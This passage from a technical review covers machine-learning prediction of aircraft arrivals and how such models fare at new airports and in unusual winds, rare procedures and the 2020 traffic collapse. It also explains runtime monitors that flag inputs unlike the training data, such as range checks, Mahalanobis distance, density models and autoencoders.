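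A developer can also leave out position and describe only motion, using track (the direction of travel over the ground), groundspeed, altitude and elapsed time. Software then rebuilds the path by adding up the steps, each of which moves the aircraft *v* sin *χ* Δ*t* east and *v* cos *χ* Δ*t* north, where *v* is the groundspeed and *χ* the track. Errors also add up, so a track that is wrong by 2 degrees for 30 nautical miles puts the aircraft about one nautical mile to the side.

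*Learning to Land Anywhere* uses this representation, which is unaffected by moving the map. The paper also describes it as unaffected by rotating the map, but track is an angle from north, so rotating an approach by 90 degrees changes every track value by 90 degrees. A model trained on landings towards the south-east has therefore learned different track values from those of the same approach to an east–west runway. Subtracting the runway heading from each track value would remove the difference.

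Leaving out position makes predictions less accurate at the home airport. Prutsch and colleagues compared the options at Butler, again by the final error of the best of five paths. The error was 0.60 km with absolute coordinates and 0.98 km with only motion relative to the aircraft's own position and heading. Adding the aircraft's position and orientation as a separate input brought the error back to 0.60 km. The model needs to relate the aircraft to the runway, but it learns where the runway is only implicitly, from the flights. Prutsch and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model's use at other airports without further training.

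The alternative is to give the model the local layout as an input. Navarro and colleagues give their model the 100 nearest points of the airport map for each aircraft, in coordinates relative to one aircraft in the scene. *Inferring Traffic Models in Terminal Airspace from Flight Tracks and Procedures* (Jung and Kochenderfer, 2023) models how far aircraft deviate from the published procedure. An engineer can then insert a new procedure and sample deviations around it, which Barratt and colleagues' model does not allow. But Jung and Kochenderfer demonstrated the method on arrivals at JFK, and it relies on crews deviating from the new procedure much as they did from the old ones.

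*Queue up for takeoff* (2025) covers a different problem, predicting flight delays. It describes models that were trained on US flights, using only inputs also available for European flights, and did worse on the European ones. The paper reports only "some evidence" that leaving out region-specific inputs helps a model transfer.

### Generating Dublin landings from Zürich data

In *Learning to Land Anywhere*, Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues tested transfer with four kinds of generative model: diffusion, flow matching, latent diffusion and latent flow matching. The two latent kinds apply the same methods to a compressed code for each path. They trained each model on the Zürich landings and then fine-tuned it on 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the Dublin training data. For comparison, they also trained a model of each kind from scratch on all the Dublin data.

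The researchers generated 100 landings from each model and compared them with real Dublin landings kept out of training. They compared path shapes using dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths in order, allowing one path to run faster than the other, and adds up the distances between matched points. A lower total means a closer match.

| Path-shape distance | Dublin data only | Zürich, then 0% of Dublin | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
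|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 29.1 | 118.2 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| Flow matching | 26.6 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Latent diffusion | 22.8 | 34.8 | 24.9 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Latent flow matching | 38.0 | 48.9 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 27.4 |

Every model trained without Dublin data did worse than its counterpart trained only on Dublin data, and the diffusion model failed badly. Runway direction may have contributed, since most Zürich arrivals land towards the south-east, whereas Dublin's main runway lies east–west. The label each model received to specify the airport may also have contributed, since the Dublin label was absent from training before fine-tuning.

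The diffusion model improved most with a little local data. With 5% of the Dublin data (at most about 1,000 landings, or three days of traffic), its path-shape distance was lower than that of the diffusion model trained on all the Dublin data. This result is less impressive given that the Dublin-only latent diffusion model scored 22.8, about the same as the transferred diffusion model at 5% and 20%. The transferred models also had more training in total, which may explain part of their advantage at 100%.

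The study also does not isolate what the Zürich data contributed at 5%, because the team trained its from-scratch models only on the full set and had none trained on the same 1,000 Dublin landings for comparison.

Two further measures compare the generated landings with the real ones as a group. The diffusion model's energy distance fell from 1.23 with no Dublin data to 0.69 with 5% of it, compared with 0.66 for the Dublin-only model. Its maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) fell from 0.75 to 0.10, compared with 0.11. Neither difference from the Dublin-only model was statistically significant. With 100% of the Dublin data, energy distance had barely improved further, to 0.67, and MMD had risen slightly, to 0.13.

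The other models were less consistent. Latent diffusion matched its Dublin-only energy distance of 0.68 with 20% of the data, but its MMD rose from 0.13 at 20% to 0.23 at 100%. Flow matching produced its best path shapes at 50%, but its MMD rose from 0.07 to 0.26 there. Larsen and colleagues interpret this as a better fit to some arrival paths but worse coverage of the full range. Latent flow matching had the weakest Dublin-only model but improved on all three measures. Its energy distance fell from 0.81 to 0.68 and its MMD from 0.17 to 0.06 at 100%.

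All three measures use only latitude and longitude. A generated landing could descend too steeply or fly much too fast and still score well, so the results reflect the shape of the ground track and provide little information about descent or timing.

The models also generate landings rather than predict them. Each produces a set of tracks meant to resemble Dublin's traffic as a whole, which is useful for simulation. Nobody tested whether a model could predict the rest of a particular flight from its first part. A generator could reproduce the share of Dublin's traffic on each path perfectly and still not help predict which path the next aircraft will take.

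Every kind of model had trouble with the rarely flown arrivals on the western side of Dublin. With 5% to 20% of the data, the diffusion model reproduced the busy eastern paths but made errors on entries from the south-west. These errors were smaller with 100% of the data, but they remained. The other three also produced too few western arrivals. The Dublin data had no runway labels, so the team could not specify a landing runway and the models had to reproduce the mix of runways on their own.

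### Runway occupancy at three US airports

A model that uses runway names cannot transfer to another airport, because the name "19" in Washington means nothing in Miami. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replaced each named input with numbers. They described the runway by its length, width, elevation and heading, the aircraft type by its maximum landing weight, and the gate by the distance between the runway and the aircraft's final stopping point. In live use, that distance would have to come from the planned gate, which can change.

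The replacement reduced accuracy little or not at all when the team trained and tested a model at the same airport. With boosted trees, the average error fell by 0.1 seconds at Washington National and 0.2 seconds at Miami, and rose by 0.3 seconds at Phoenix.

To test transfer, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on all the data from one airport plus 10% to 90% of the target airport's flights, and tested it on the rest. They trained a second model on the local share alone. Comparing the two isolates the value of the outside data, and the Dublin study lacks this comparison. With local shares of 10% to 40%, the outside data reduced the typical error of a random forest in four of the six pairs of source and target airports. From 50% upwards, the benefit was unclear. Using two source airports at once gave a clearer improvement at small local shares, but again none at Washington.

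The smallest share, 10%, is 123 flights at Washington and 172 at Phoenix, or about seven hours of traffic. So the outside data helped when local data were very scarce, and a day or two of local records seems to have been enough to replace them. The study used three days of data in total, so it can't show whether either model would stay accurate in another season.

The airports differed in ways that the numerical inputs do not explain. Average runway occupancy time was 38 seconds at Washington, 46 at Phoenix and 53 at Miami. Occupancy time depends heavily on where the exits are, but the team left out exit positions and types because nobody knows, when the model makes its prediction, which exit an aircraft will take. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which runways of identical length and width had significantly different occupancy times. Such runways give the model nearly the same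 inputs but have different occupancy times, so moving the model between them is a concept shift.

The model receives the average occupancy time on the same runway over the previous 30 minutes. This input may compensate for the lack of training at the new airport, because it reflects the effect of the runway's exits without any retraining. It is missing when the runway has just opened or a change of wind has reversed the direction of landing.

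### Arrival spacing at Lisbon and Barcelona

The EU-funded ORCI project is developing a tool that helps controllers decide when to turn an aircraft towards the final approach. The tool predicts how far apart two arrivals would be if the controller began the turn instruction immediately, according to *Optimised Runway Centreline Interception*, a page from SESAR JU, the EU's air traffic research partnership.

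The project chose two airports with contrasting layouts. Barcelona uses a trombone, in which aircraft fly away from the airport alongside the runway and then turn back. Controllers lengthen or shorten this leg to adjust the spacing. Lisbon uses point merge, in which aircraft fly along an arc at a nearly constant distance from a single point, and the controller sends each one directly to that point when the gap ahead is large enough. *Testing Applicability of Point Merge Systems for Göteborg Landvetter Airport* reports a 2021 count of 44 airports in 20 countries with point merge.

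The distance a delayed turn adds depends on the layout. On a trombone, each extra mile before the turn adds about two miles to the flight, one out and one back. On a point-merge arc, each extra mile adds only about one, because the remaining distance to the merge point stays the same. A model that had learned the trombone relation would overestimate the distance added by a delayed turn at Lisbon by a factor of about two.

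The team built separate models for Barcelona and Lisbon. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's research-results site, they used three months of radar data from each airport, training on 75% and testing on the other 25%. They compared linear regression with random forests and boosted trees, and chose linear regression because it balanced accuracy with ease of explanation. Barcelona has one model for the start of the turn and another for when the aircraft settles on the final approach. Lisbon has one for each side of its point-merge system.

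CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* reports an average error of about 0.4 nautical miles in predicted spacing, which controllers called a good starting point. That is about 10 seconds of flight at 140 knots, or 13% of a three-mile gap, so a controller would need to add a margin to use the prediction.

The project shows that one method can work with two airport layouts, but not that a model trained on one layout works on the other. The project trained each model on data from its own airport, just as developers usually calibrate spacing tools to local traffic. The data also covered only one landing direction per airport, runway 24R at Barcelona and runway 02 at Lisbon. When the wind reverses and aircraft land at Lisbon in the opposite direction, they join the final approach from the other side, which poses much the same problem for the models as a new airport would. The tool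 is at an early stage, and CORDIS's *Optimised Runway Centreline Interception* lists an economic evaluation at technology readiness level 2 out of 9.

### Tests that leave out whole airports

In the most thorough test of this kind, Navarro and colleagues trained a model to predict the next 50 seconds of movement from the last 10, for aircraft and vehicles that were taxiing, taking off or landing. Their data include only the last part of an approach, below 2,000 feet and close to the runway. In one experiment they trained on seven of the ten airports, leaving out Los Angeles, New Orleans and JFK. The table gives the distance between the true final position and the nearest of four predictions.

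| Final position error | Trained on this airport only | Trained on all ten | Trained on the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 88 m | 72 m | 86 m |
| New Orleans | 26 m | 33 m | 55 m |
| JFK | 41 m | 41 m | 43 m |

The loss at New Orleans is surprising because the airport has only two runways and the simplest map of the ten. Los Angeles has the most complex map, yet the model did no worse there than one trained locally. A developer could not have guessed these results from the layouts. Each airport's data also came from a different month, so seasonal differences may have affected the comparison.

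The result at Los Angeles looks good partly because the local model used for comparison was weak. *DESCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) presents a newer model for the same task. This model selects the runways and taxiways an aircraft can reach, rather than the nearest map points. Trained on Los Angeles alone, it had an error of 45 m, compared with 89 m for a model of the older kind. The 86 m error without local data is poor by comparison, at nearly twice that of the newer model.

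Navarro and colleagues conclude that more varied training airports improve results at unseen ones. For the three airports in the table, the average error fell from 106 m after training on one airport to 75 m on two, 64 m on three and 59 m on four, but was 61 m on seven. The amount of data grew along with the number of airports, so either may explain the early gains.

A shared model can be less accurate than separate models even when it is trained on every airport. *DESCENT* reports an average error of 42 m for one model trained on all ten airports, compared with 38 m for ten separate models. The error increased most at Anchorage, from 44 to 53 m, and decreased slightly at JFK and New Orleans. Prutsch and colleagues suggest that airports with unusual patterns of operation may need their own model.

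There is less evidence for airfields without a control tower. The *ASCENT* experiments include a second airport, Allegheny County, but it has a tower, and the team trained and tested on it separately.

### Local data and rare arrivals

A model can learn what is common at an airport, such as the direction of the main runway, the usual turn and the typical occupancy time, from a few hundred or a thousand local flights. But a sample of that size may include no landings on a rarely used runway. At JFK, runway 13R receives 0.05% of arrivals, so 1,000 landings would include 0.5 on that runway on average. If landings were independent, the chance of having none would be 61%. The true chance is higher because the wind that brings a runway into use lasts for hours, so its landings are grouped on a few days.

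A total score barely reflects a model's failure on rare arrival directions. In a test with 100 generated landings, a direction with a 2% share should appear twice, so a model that never produces it scores only slightly worse. The Dublin diffusion model could therefore improve its path-shape distance from 23 to 16 while still producing too few western arrivals. To learn how a model handles such arrivals, a developer needs a separate score for each direction, and enough flights in each to calculate one.

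Larsen and colleagues propose adding artificial examples of rare paths or emphasising these paths more during fine-tuning, but they tested neither. Runway-centred inputs help partly, because the last few miles to a seldom-used runway resemble those to a busy one. The route that leads there, and the point where controllers turn aircraft onto it, must still come from flights that used that runway or from its published procedure.

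## Unusual winds and atypical procedures

Aircraft land into the wind where they can, so a change in wind direction can bring a seldom-used runway into use at an airport with plenty of data on its other runways. Wind also affects ground speed, how much speed crews add on approach and the time between landings. A model may have learned these effects only from days with ordinary winds, or it may receive no wind data.

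### How wind affects an arrival

A headwind slows an aircraft over the ground. *The current practice of separation delivery at major European airports* (van Baren, Chalon-Morgan and Treve, 2015) sorts about 50,000 arrivals at five airports, mostly from 2012 and 2013, by the headwind at the runway surface. Average groundspeed fell by roughly as much as the headwind rose, and more steeply once the headwind exceeded 15 knots.

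The speed a crew adds for wind matters mainly in the last four miles before the threshold. Until then, controllers typically tell crews to hold an airspeed of 160 knots, so each knot of headwind reduces groundspeed by one knot. The crew then flies its own final approach speed, which includes any addition for wind. This speed can vary by 20 knots either way within one aircraft type, and controllers usually don't know it.

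Wind also changes the time between arrivals. Van Baren and colleagues found that the margin controllers left above the minimum distance hardly varied with headwind, so the same gap took longer to fly. The time between arrivals grew by about one second for each extra 5 knots of headwind up to 15 knots, and by about eight seconds beyond that. A model that continued the trend from the calmer days would predict one extra second instead of eight. Part of the jump may come from differences between airports, because one of the five had more than its share of strong headwinds. In visibility below one mile, which affected fewer than 1% of flights, the margin was about half a mile larger, which adds 13 seconds per landing at 140 knots.

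Wind largely determines which end of the runway aircraft use. *Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer* (2025) examines aircraft arriving at Singapore from the west, 200 nautical miles out. The distribution of their remaining flight times had one peak for landings on the south end but two for landings on the north end, which can require a detour to the north. If a model predicts the average of the two peaks, it may give a time at which few aircraft land.

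### Extreme winds and missing winds

Suppose a model takes an aircraft's position *x* and the headwind *h* as inputs, and its training flights had headwinds of up to 25 knots. In a 45-knot headwind, its prediction depends on its mathematical form, as in the earlier headwind calculation, and may be poor. But because the headwind is an input, a simple range check would detect the unusual value.

A model that receives only the position learns an average over the winds in its training data:

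*f*(*x*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *x*) × E[*y* | *x*, *h*]

Here *P*(*h* | *x*) is how often each headwind occurred among training flights at that position, and E[*y* | *x*, *h*] is the average outcome in that wind. The 45-knot headwind has no weight in this sum because no training flight at that position encountered it. If the aircraft follows the usual path, the prediction is the same as on a calm day, and no check of the model's inputs can detect the difference. The strong wind is a covariate shift for the first model and a concept shift for the second.

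Many models fall between these two cases because they receive groundspeed, which reflects the wind at the aircraft's present position but not further down the approach. Van Baren and colleagues mention one difficult combination, a tailwind where the aircraft joins the final approach and a headwind at the threshold. If a model assumes that a 15-knot tailwind will last to the runway, it will predict that an aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots will cover the last four miles in 93 seconds. If the aircraft has a 20-knot headwind over those miles instead, it will take 120 seconds.

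The wind higher up can be quite different from the wind reported at the surface. Some models take wind as two numbers for each flight, one for each horizontal direction, as Xiang and Chen (2024) do in *Data-driven Probabilistic Trajectory Learning with High Temporal Resolution in Terminal Airspace*. These numbers can represent a strong wind, but not a wind that changes as the aircraft descends.

The movements of other aircraft can partly make up for a missing weather input. Kim and colleagues describe a case at Incheon in which a controller turned a Korean Air flight off its usual path under nearly complete cloud cover. Their model, which has no weather input, then predicted much later landings for the aircraft behind, with wider uncertainty for those furthest out. The researchers suspect that the cloud prompted the turn, but they could not confirm it. This effect cannot improve the prediction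 for the first aircraft to meet bad weather, because no aircraft ahead of it has deviated yet.

### Wind changes on final approach at Tenerife South

At Tenerife South airport in Spain, a nearby volcano disturbs the wind. On the last three miles to runway 07, the headwind can increase rapidly, up to 40 knots. The aircraft then gains airspeed and lift and tends to rise above its intended path.

Nichanian, Koch and Li (2025), in *Applying artificial neural networks for multidimensional anomaly detection*, studied flight recorder data from 1,332 approaches that one airline flew to this runway in Airbus A320s between January 2018 and July 2022. The recorders did not log the headwind, so the team calculated it by subtracting groundspeed from true airspeed. They took its value every 25 feet over the last 1,000 feet of descent and compared each value with the headwind at the threshold. This gave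 a profile of about 40 numbers for each approach.

The team then grouped the profiles using a self-organising map with a four-by-four grid of typical profiles. For each approach, the algorithm finds the closest typical profile and shifts it, along with its neighbours on the grid, slightly towards the approach. After many repetitions, similar approaches end up in the same or adjacent cells. The method does not need flights to be labelled by whether they met a wind change.

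Most of the 16 groups had a steady headwind or one that changed slightly or gradually. In three groups, the headwind rose by about 15 knots or more within roughly 250 feet of descent. The rise began at about 750 feet in one group, 500 in another and 250 in the third. The three groups contained 88 approaches, or 6.6% of the total. On these flights, airspeed climbed above its target and the engines dropped back to idle.

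The validation was limited. The airline's own analysis, which looks for measurements outside set limits, had found 27 flights with wind changes among the same approaches, but Nichanian and colleagues do not report how many of these were among their 88. They had the wind at the runway threshold and the airport's weather report for each approach, but did not check the groups against independent measurements of the wind along the final approach.

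The groups were not clearly separate either, although the paper's abstract calls them well differentiated. For each flight, the silhouette score compares the average distance *a* to flights in its own group with the average distance *b* to those in the nearest other group:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The study's score was −0.007. Its results on other measures were better. For example, its trustworthiness score of 0.92 out of 1 indicates that approaches close together on the map mostly had similar profiles.

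The figure of 88 therefore depends on where the map divided a continuous range of wind patterns. The team left out a group whose average headwind rose by about 10 knots at scattered heights between 900 and 200 feet. This group may include some flights with abrupt changes, because averaging sharp rises at different heights produces a gentle slope. The team also removed a few go-arounds, and strong wind changes may have caused some of them.

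The study helps show which predictions would become less accurate, although it did not test a predictive model. At a constant airspeed of 140 knots, a headwind that jumps from 5 to 20 knots at a height of 500 feet delays the landing by about five seconds. A time-to-fly model could miss this wind change completely and still be accurate enough for many uses, but a model that predicts unstable approaches would miss one of their causes.

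### Measuring errors on windy days

A developer could measure directly how strong winds affect a model's predictions by leaving the windiest days out of training and comparing the model's error on those days with its error on ordinary days. The same test would work for thunderstorms and for wind shear, which is a sudden change of wind along the flight path. No such test appears to have been published for thunderstorm days. The measurements from Tenerife and the five European airports show how wind changes flights, but not how much it worsens predictions.

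Large errors on days with unusual winds barely change a model's overall test score, as with rare arrival directions. If 2% of flights meet strong winds and the model's average error on them is 15 seconds instead of the usual 5, its overall average error rises only from 5.0 to 5.2 seconds.

Models also need a separate test for thunderstorms because crews fly around them and controllers close routes. A model could predict approaches well in a steady 40-knot headwind and still fail when a storm blocks the usual arrival path in light wind.

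### Procedures that crews seldom fly

An unusual procedure can change a model's inputs, how those inputs relate to the outcome, or both. In a visual approach, the crew steers by sight of the runway and may turn towards it early. In a circling approach, the crew follows the instruments towards one runway and then turns by sight to land on another.

| Case | Inputs | Relation between inputs and outcome |
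|---|---|---|
| Rarely used runway | Unfamiliar positions and headings | Changes on the way to the runway, but hardly at all over the last few miles |
| Visual approach | Familiar until the crew turns in | Changes, because the path may be shorter |
| Circling approach | Familiar until the aircraft leaves the straight path | Changes, because the aircraft flies further and lands on another runway |
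| Steeper glide path | Unfamiliar heights and descent rates | Changes little for a given distance, but clearly for a given height |
| New arrival route | Unfamiliar where it departs from the old route | Changes at points that both routes share |
| Emergency return | Often unfamiliar, with a heavy aircraft turning back soon after take-off | Changes, because controllers give the aircraft priority |

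Circling and visual approaches are hard to predict because, until the turn, the aircraft may have the same position, height and speed as one making an ordinary landing. The model will predict an ordinary landing unless its inputs also include the type of approach that the controller has cleared.

On a steeper glide path, the error depends on which inputs the model has learned to use. On a standard 3-degree path, an aircraft five miles out is about 1,590 feet above the runway. On a 3.5-degree path, it is at that height 4.3 miles out. A model that relies on distance still predicts the time to landing nearly correctly, but one that relies on height overestimates it by about 18 seconds at 140 knots. A model trained to recognise unstable approaches might also classify a correctly flown steep approach as too high.

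An aircraft making an emergency return gets priority, which also delays other aircraft whose own inputs may look normal. *Reference datasets for in-flight emergency situations* (2020) contains tracks of flights between January 2018 and January 2020 that broadcast transponder code 7700, the signal for a general emergency. It includes no predictions, so it gives no error figures. A developer could use it to test a model, after separating the aircraft that returned to their departure airport from those that continued or diverted.

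### Leaving out a runway or an arrival route

Jung and Kochenderfer trained their model of deviations from published procedures on arrivals to every runway at JFK except 13L, then generated 1,000 arrivals to 13L and compared them with 1,200 real ones. The generated tracks followed the general pattern of the traffic but missed what was distinctive about each procedure, because the model pools the deviations from all of them. The generated tracks also included far more flight at around 100 knots than the real ones, although most of these aircraft cannot fly that slowly.

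This test was easier than a test on a new procedure would be. Controllers at JFK direct each aircraft to the final approach individually, with no published route, so the researchers derived typical paths from the recorded tracks and used them as the procedures. For the test on 13L, the model received paths based on real 13L traffic, which an engineer designing a new route would not have.

Jung and Kochenderfer also applied the JFK model to runway 36C at Charlotte Douglas airport in North Carolina, where routes are mostly straight rather than curved as they are at JFK. The generated tracks resembled JFK's traffic more than Charlotte's, and some real Charlotte arrivals followed none of the procedures supplied to the model. They conclude that the method does not generalize to procedures that differ markedly from those in the training data.

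*Predicting aircraft trajectory uncertainties for terminal airspace design evaluation*, a Hong Kong study by Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2023), comes closer to testing a new arrival route. The team trained a small neural network on 22,552 flights along three arrival routes and tested it on 8,246 flights along a fourth. Its inputs describe the aircraft relative to the runway and the published route, and include the distance left to fly and the distance to the nearest waypoint. The network predicts how widely flights scatter around the route at points three miles apart, giving three standard deviations for position and one each for groundspeed and vertical speed.

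The researchers defined accuracy as 100% minus the average percentage error in these standard deviations. On the unseen route, average accuracy was 87.4% for the network, 83.8% for a random forest and 82.9% for a support vector model, which predicts from similarity to training examples. A Gaussian process averaged 67.8%, with 44.5% for one sideways position measure. Gaussian processes tend to return to their prior away from the training data, which may explain part of the low accuracy, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

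Like the scores for the generated Dublin landings, these figures do not measure how well the network predicts a particular flight. The study also gives no accuracy for new flights on the three familiar routes, so it is unclear how much of the 12.6% error comes from the change of route. Zhu and colleagues then generated tracks by adding random deviations to the published route. This method cannot reproduce holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and a new route might well lead to more holding until controllers get used to it.

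The generated flights burned an average of 1,127 kg of fuel, compared with 1,137 kg for real ones. The close agreement helps a planner who needs a total for the whole route, but errors on individual flights can cancel out in an average.

The unseen route was also one that controllers had used for years. A real redesign would change their habits as well as the routes. No published test appears to have trained a model on flights before a redesign and measured its error on flights after it.

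### The traffic collapse of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed air traffic abruptly, which gave researchers two distinct periods to compare. In *Flight safety during Covid-19*, Jarry, Delahaye and Feron (2021) studied Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, where traffic in April 2020 was about 90% below its level a year earlier. They built a model of normal energy management from 21,895 landings in May 2019. An aircraft's energy depends on its height and speed, and too much makes a stable approach difficult. The model scores each point of a flight between 0 and 1, and the researchers classified a flight as atypical if its score exceeded 0.7 for more than two miles.

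The share of atypical flights rose from 6% in May 2019 to 9.4% among the 4,583 landings between 16 March and 20 April 2020. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may arise because the model was trained on the May 2019 flights but not on the 2020 ones, though with so many flights this effect is probably small.

The airport soon closed its southern pair of runways, and about 70% of operations now faced east, probably because of the weather. One of the eastward runways already had a high share of atypical flights before the pandemic. With so little traffic, controllers could also give flights shortcuts, some of them through airspace normally used by flights to nearby Le Bourget airport, which was closed.

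To reduce the effect of runway choice, Jarry and colleagues compared only eastward landings on the two northern runways, 3,809 before the pandemic and 3,189 during it. During the pandemic, aircraft typically joined the final approach 10 to 15 miles from the threshold instead of 15 to 20. Those that took a shortcut had less distance to descend and slow down, and some had to descend onto the glide path from above. Among atypical flights, the share well above the usual altitudes rose from 40% to 53%.

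The study measured how unusual the flights were, not prediction error, but its results suggest how large that error could be. As on Barcelona's trombone, turning back five miles earlier than usual shortens the route by about ten miles, or three minutes at 200 knots. A landing-time model trained in 2019 would not account for the early turn, so it could predict a landing about three minutes too late.

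There is little direct evidence on prediction error before and after the collapse in air traffic during the pandemic. A datascience.aero blog post, *Tips to re-train Machine Learning models using post-COVID-19 data*, lists runway occupancy among the predictions the pandemic affected, but gives no figures.

Measurements exist for the related task of predicting whether flights will be delayed. *Aeolus* (2025) compares models trained on March to August 2020 with models trained only on July and August, testing both on September and October. Leaving out March to June, the four most abnormal months, raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, despite the smaller training set. The AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, rose by 0.023. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one of the models trained on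 all six months scored only 0.61. The experiment shows that abnormal months can make poor training data, but it did not test how a model trained before the pandemic performed during it.

### Rare conditions in combination

Unusual conditions often have a common cause. Suppose a strong wind from an unusual direction blows 2% of the time, and a certain runway is in use 2% of the time. The two would coincide for about 3.5 hours a year if they were independent, but for up to 175 hours if the wind is the reason for using the runway.

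The effects of unusual winds and atypical procedures can also multiply, because flight time is distance divided by speed. An aircraft with 20 miles to fly at a groundspeed of 160 knots needs 450 seconds. An extra 40 knots of headwind adds 150 seconds, and a route 10 miles longer adds 225. Together they add 450 seconds, which is 75 more than a developer might expect from testing each change separately.

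Heavy traffic can make the difference much larger. If arrivals land 90 seconds apart, a runway can take 40 an hour. The eight-second increase that van Baren and colleagues measured in strong headwinds reduces this to just under 37. At 20 arrivals an hour, the lost capacity causes little delay. At a steady 39 an hour, a queue builds up, and after two hours a newly arriving aircraft waits more than seven minutes. A test would miss nearly all of this delay unless it combined strong wind with heavy traffic.

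Testing a model on combinations of unusual winds and atypical procedures is difficult because the data contain few of them. An airport may have 300 landings in strong wind on a rarely used runway, all from two stormy afternoons. Flights on the same afternoon shared the same wind, controllers and queue, so for testing how the model would perform in the next storm, the 300 landings are closer to two independent examples than to 300.

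## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Developers cannot test a model on every combination of wind, runway and traffic, but they can add a runtime monitor, which checks each flight during operation and can reject the model's prediction. A typical monitor scores how unusual a flight's inputs are and rejects the prediction if the score passes a threshold.

Developers usually set the threshold using ordinary flights that they kept out of training. If they are willing to reject 1% of ordinary flights, they choose the score that 1% of these held-out flights exceed. A stricter threshold catches more unusual flights but also rejects more ordinary ones.

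A monitor can use information that the predictor does not receive. For example, a monitor with access to the airport's weather report can reject a time-to-fly prediction in a 45-knot headwind even if the predictor has no wind input.

### Range checks

A range check compares each value with fixed limits, such as a headwind of at most 25 knots, and rejects the flight if any value is outside them. Engineers take the limits from the ODD or from the extremes of the training data. The check is fast and easy to explain, but the false alarm rate rises with the number of values checked. If 20 independent checks each reject 1% of ordinary flights, together they reject about 18%.

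Range checks miss any condition that nobody listed, such as the runway closure at JFK. They also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the aircraft in the training data were on average 6 nautical miles from the runway and 1,900 feet above it, with standard deviations of 2 miles and 600 feet. An aircraft 10 miles out at 3,100 feet is on a normal 3-degree path, and its distance and height are both two standard deviations above average. An aircraft 10 miles out at 700 feet is dangerously low, but its height is only two standard deviations below average. A check with limits at three standard deviations would accept both aircraft.

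### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the way features vary together:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *μ* holds the average of each feature, and the covariance matrix *Σ* holds the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. If the developer first standardises the features, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, *μ* is zero. For two standardised features *a* and *b* with a correlation of 0.8, the formula becomes

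*d*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 1.6*ab*) / 0.36

Let *a* be the distance to the runway and *b* the height. The aircraft at 3,100 feet is at (2, 2), so *d*² = (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36 = 4.4 and *d* = 2.1. The aircraft at 700 feet is at (2, −2), so *d*² = (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40 and *d* = 6.3. If the features follow a bell curve, 11% of ordinary flights have a *d* of at least 2.1, but only two in a billion have a *d* of at least 6.3. A threshold of *d* = 3.0 would reject 1% of ordinary flights.

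This distance assumes that the training flights form a single oval cloud. At an airport where aircraft land in two opposite directions, the average position lies between the two streams of traffic. An aircraft at that position would score close to zero, although aircraft don't normally fly there.

Extra features also make the score less sensitive to an unusual value in any one of them. With 40 independent features, an ordinary flight has a distance of about 6.3, and the 1% threshold is 8.0. A flight that is typical in 39 features but four standard deviations from the mean in the other one has a distance of about 7.4, so the monitor accepts it.

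### Density models

A density model estimates how common each combination of inputs is. A Gaussian mixture does this by adding up several oval clouds:

*p*(*x*) = *w*₁*N*(*x*; *μ*₁, *Σ*₁) + … + *w*ₖ*N*(*x*; *μ*ₖ, *Σ*ₖ)

Each cloud has its own centre *μ*, covariance *Σ* and weight *w*, so the two landing directions can have separate clouds. The score is the negative logarithm of *p*(*x*), and developers often set the threshold to reject a chosen share of the training data, made up of the points with the lowest density.

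An input can have low density and still resemble some of the training data. For example, a monitor that rejects the 1% of flights with the lowest density could reject every arrival on JFK's seldom-used runway 13R, even though the training data include landings there.

The density also depends on how speed is expressed. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so it spreads fast flights over a wider range of values than slow ones. If a developer switches from speed to kinetic energy, the density at 160 knots falls by a quarter relative to the density at 120 knots, even though the flights are the same.

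Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a density model alone can't determine whether an input came from outside the training distribution. The model estimates how common the input is in the training data, but one would also need to know how common it is in other possible sources.

Suppose standardised headwinds average 0 on ordinary days and 2 on unusual days, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A perfect density model of ordinary days scores a strong tailwind and an equally strong headwind as equally unusual. It ranks a random unusual day as more unusual than a random ordinary one 86% of the time. Ranking days by headwind alone raises this to 92%, but a developer would need to know in advance that unusual days have stronger headwinds.

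A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to an image classifier's internal features, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the mixture's covariances towards a generic one. Detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as they did so.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Developers train it on mostly ordinary flights and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so they score each flight by its reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

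*Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) applies a method of this kind to flight recorder data from 16,000 final approaches. Each example covers ten variables over 160 seconds, around the moment the aircraft descends through 1,000 feet. Experts had labelled anomalies in flap use, path and speed, but the training did not use these labels.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a drone study, trained an autoencoder on 17,191 short stretches of flight, filtered to remove abnormal ones. It then chose an error threshold from the histogram of reconstruction errors, accepting some false alarms to catch more problems early. Only 39 stretches exceeded the threshold, and a manual check found that all of them came from abnormal flights the filter had missed. The false alarm rate on the training data was therefore zero, but it could be higher on new flights,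 because the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct these particular stretches.

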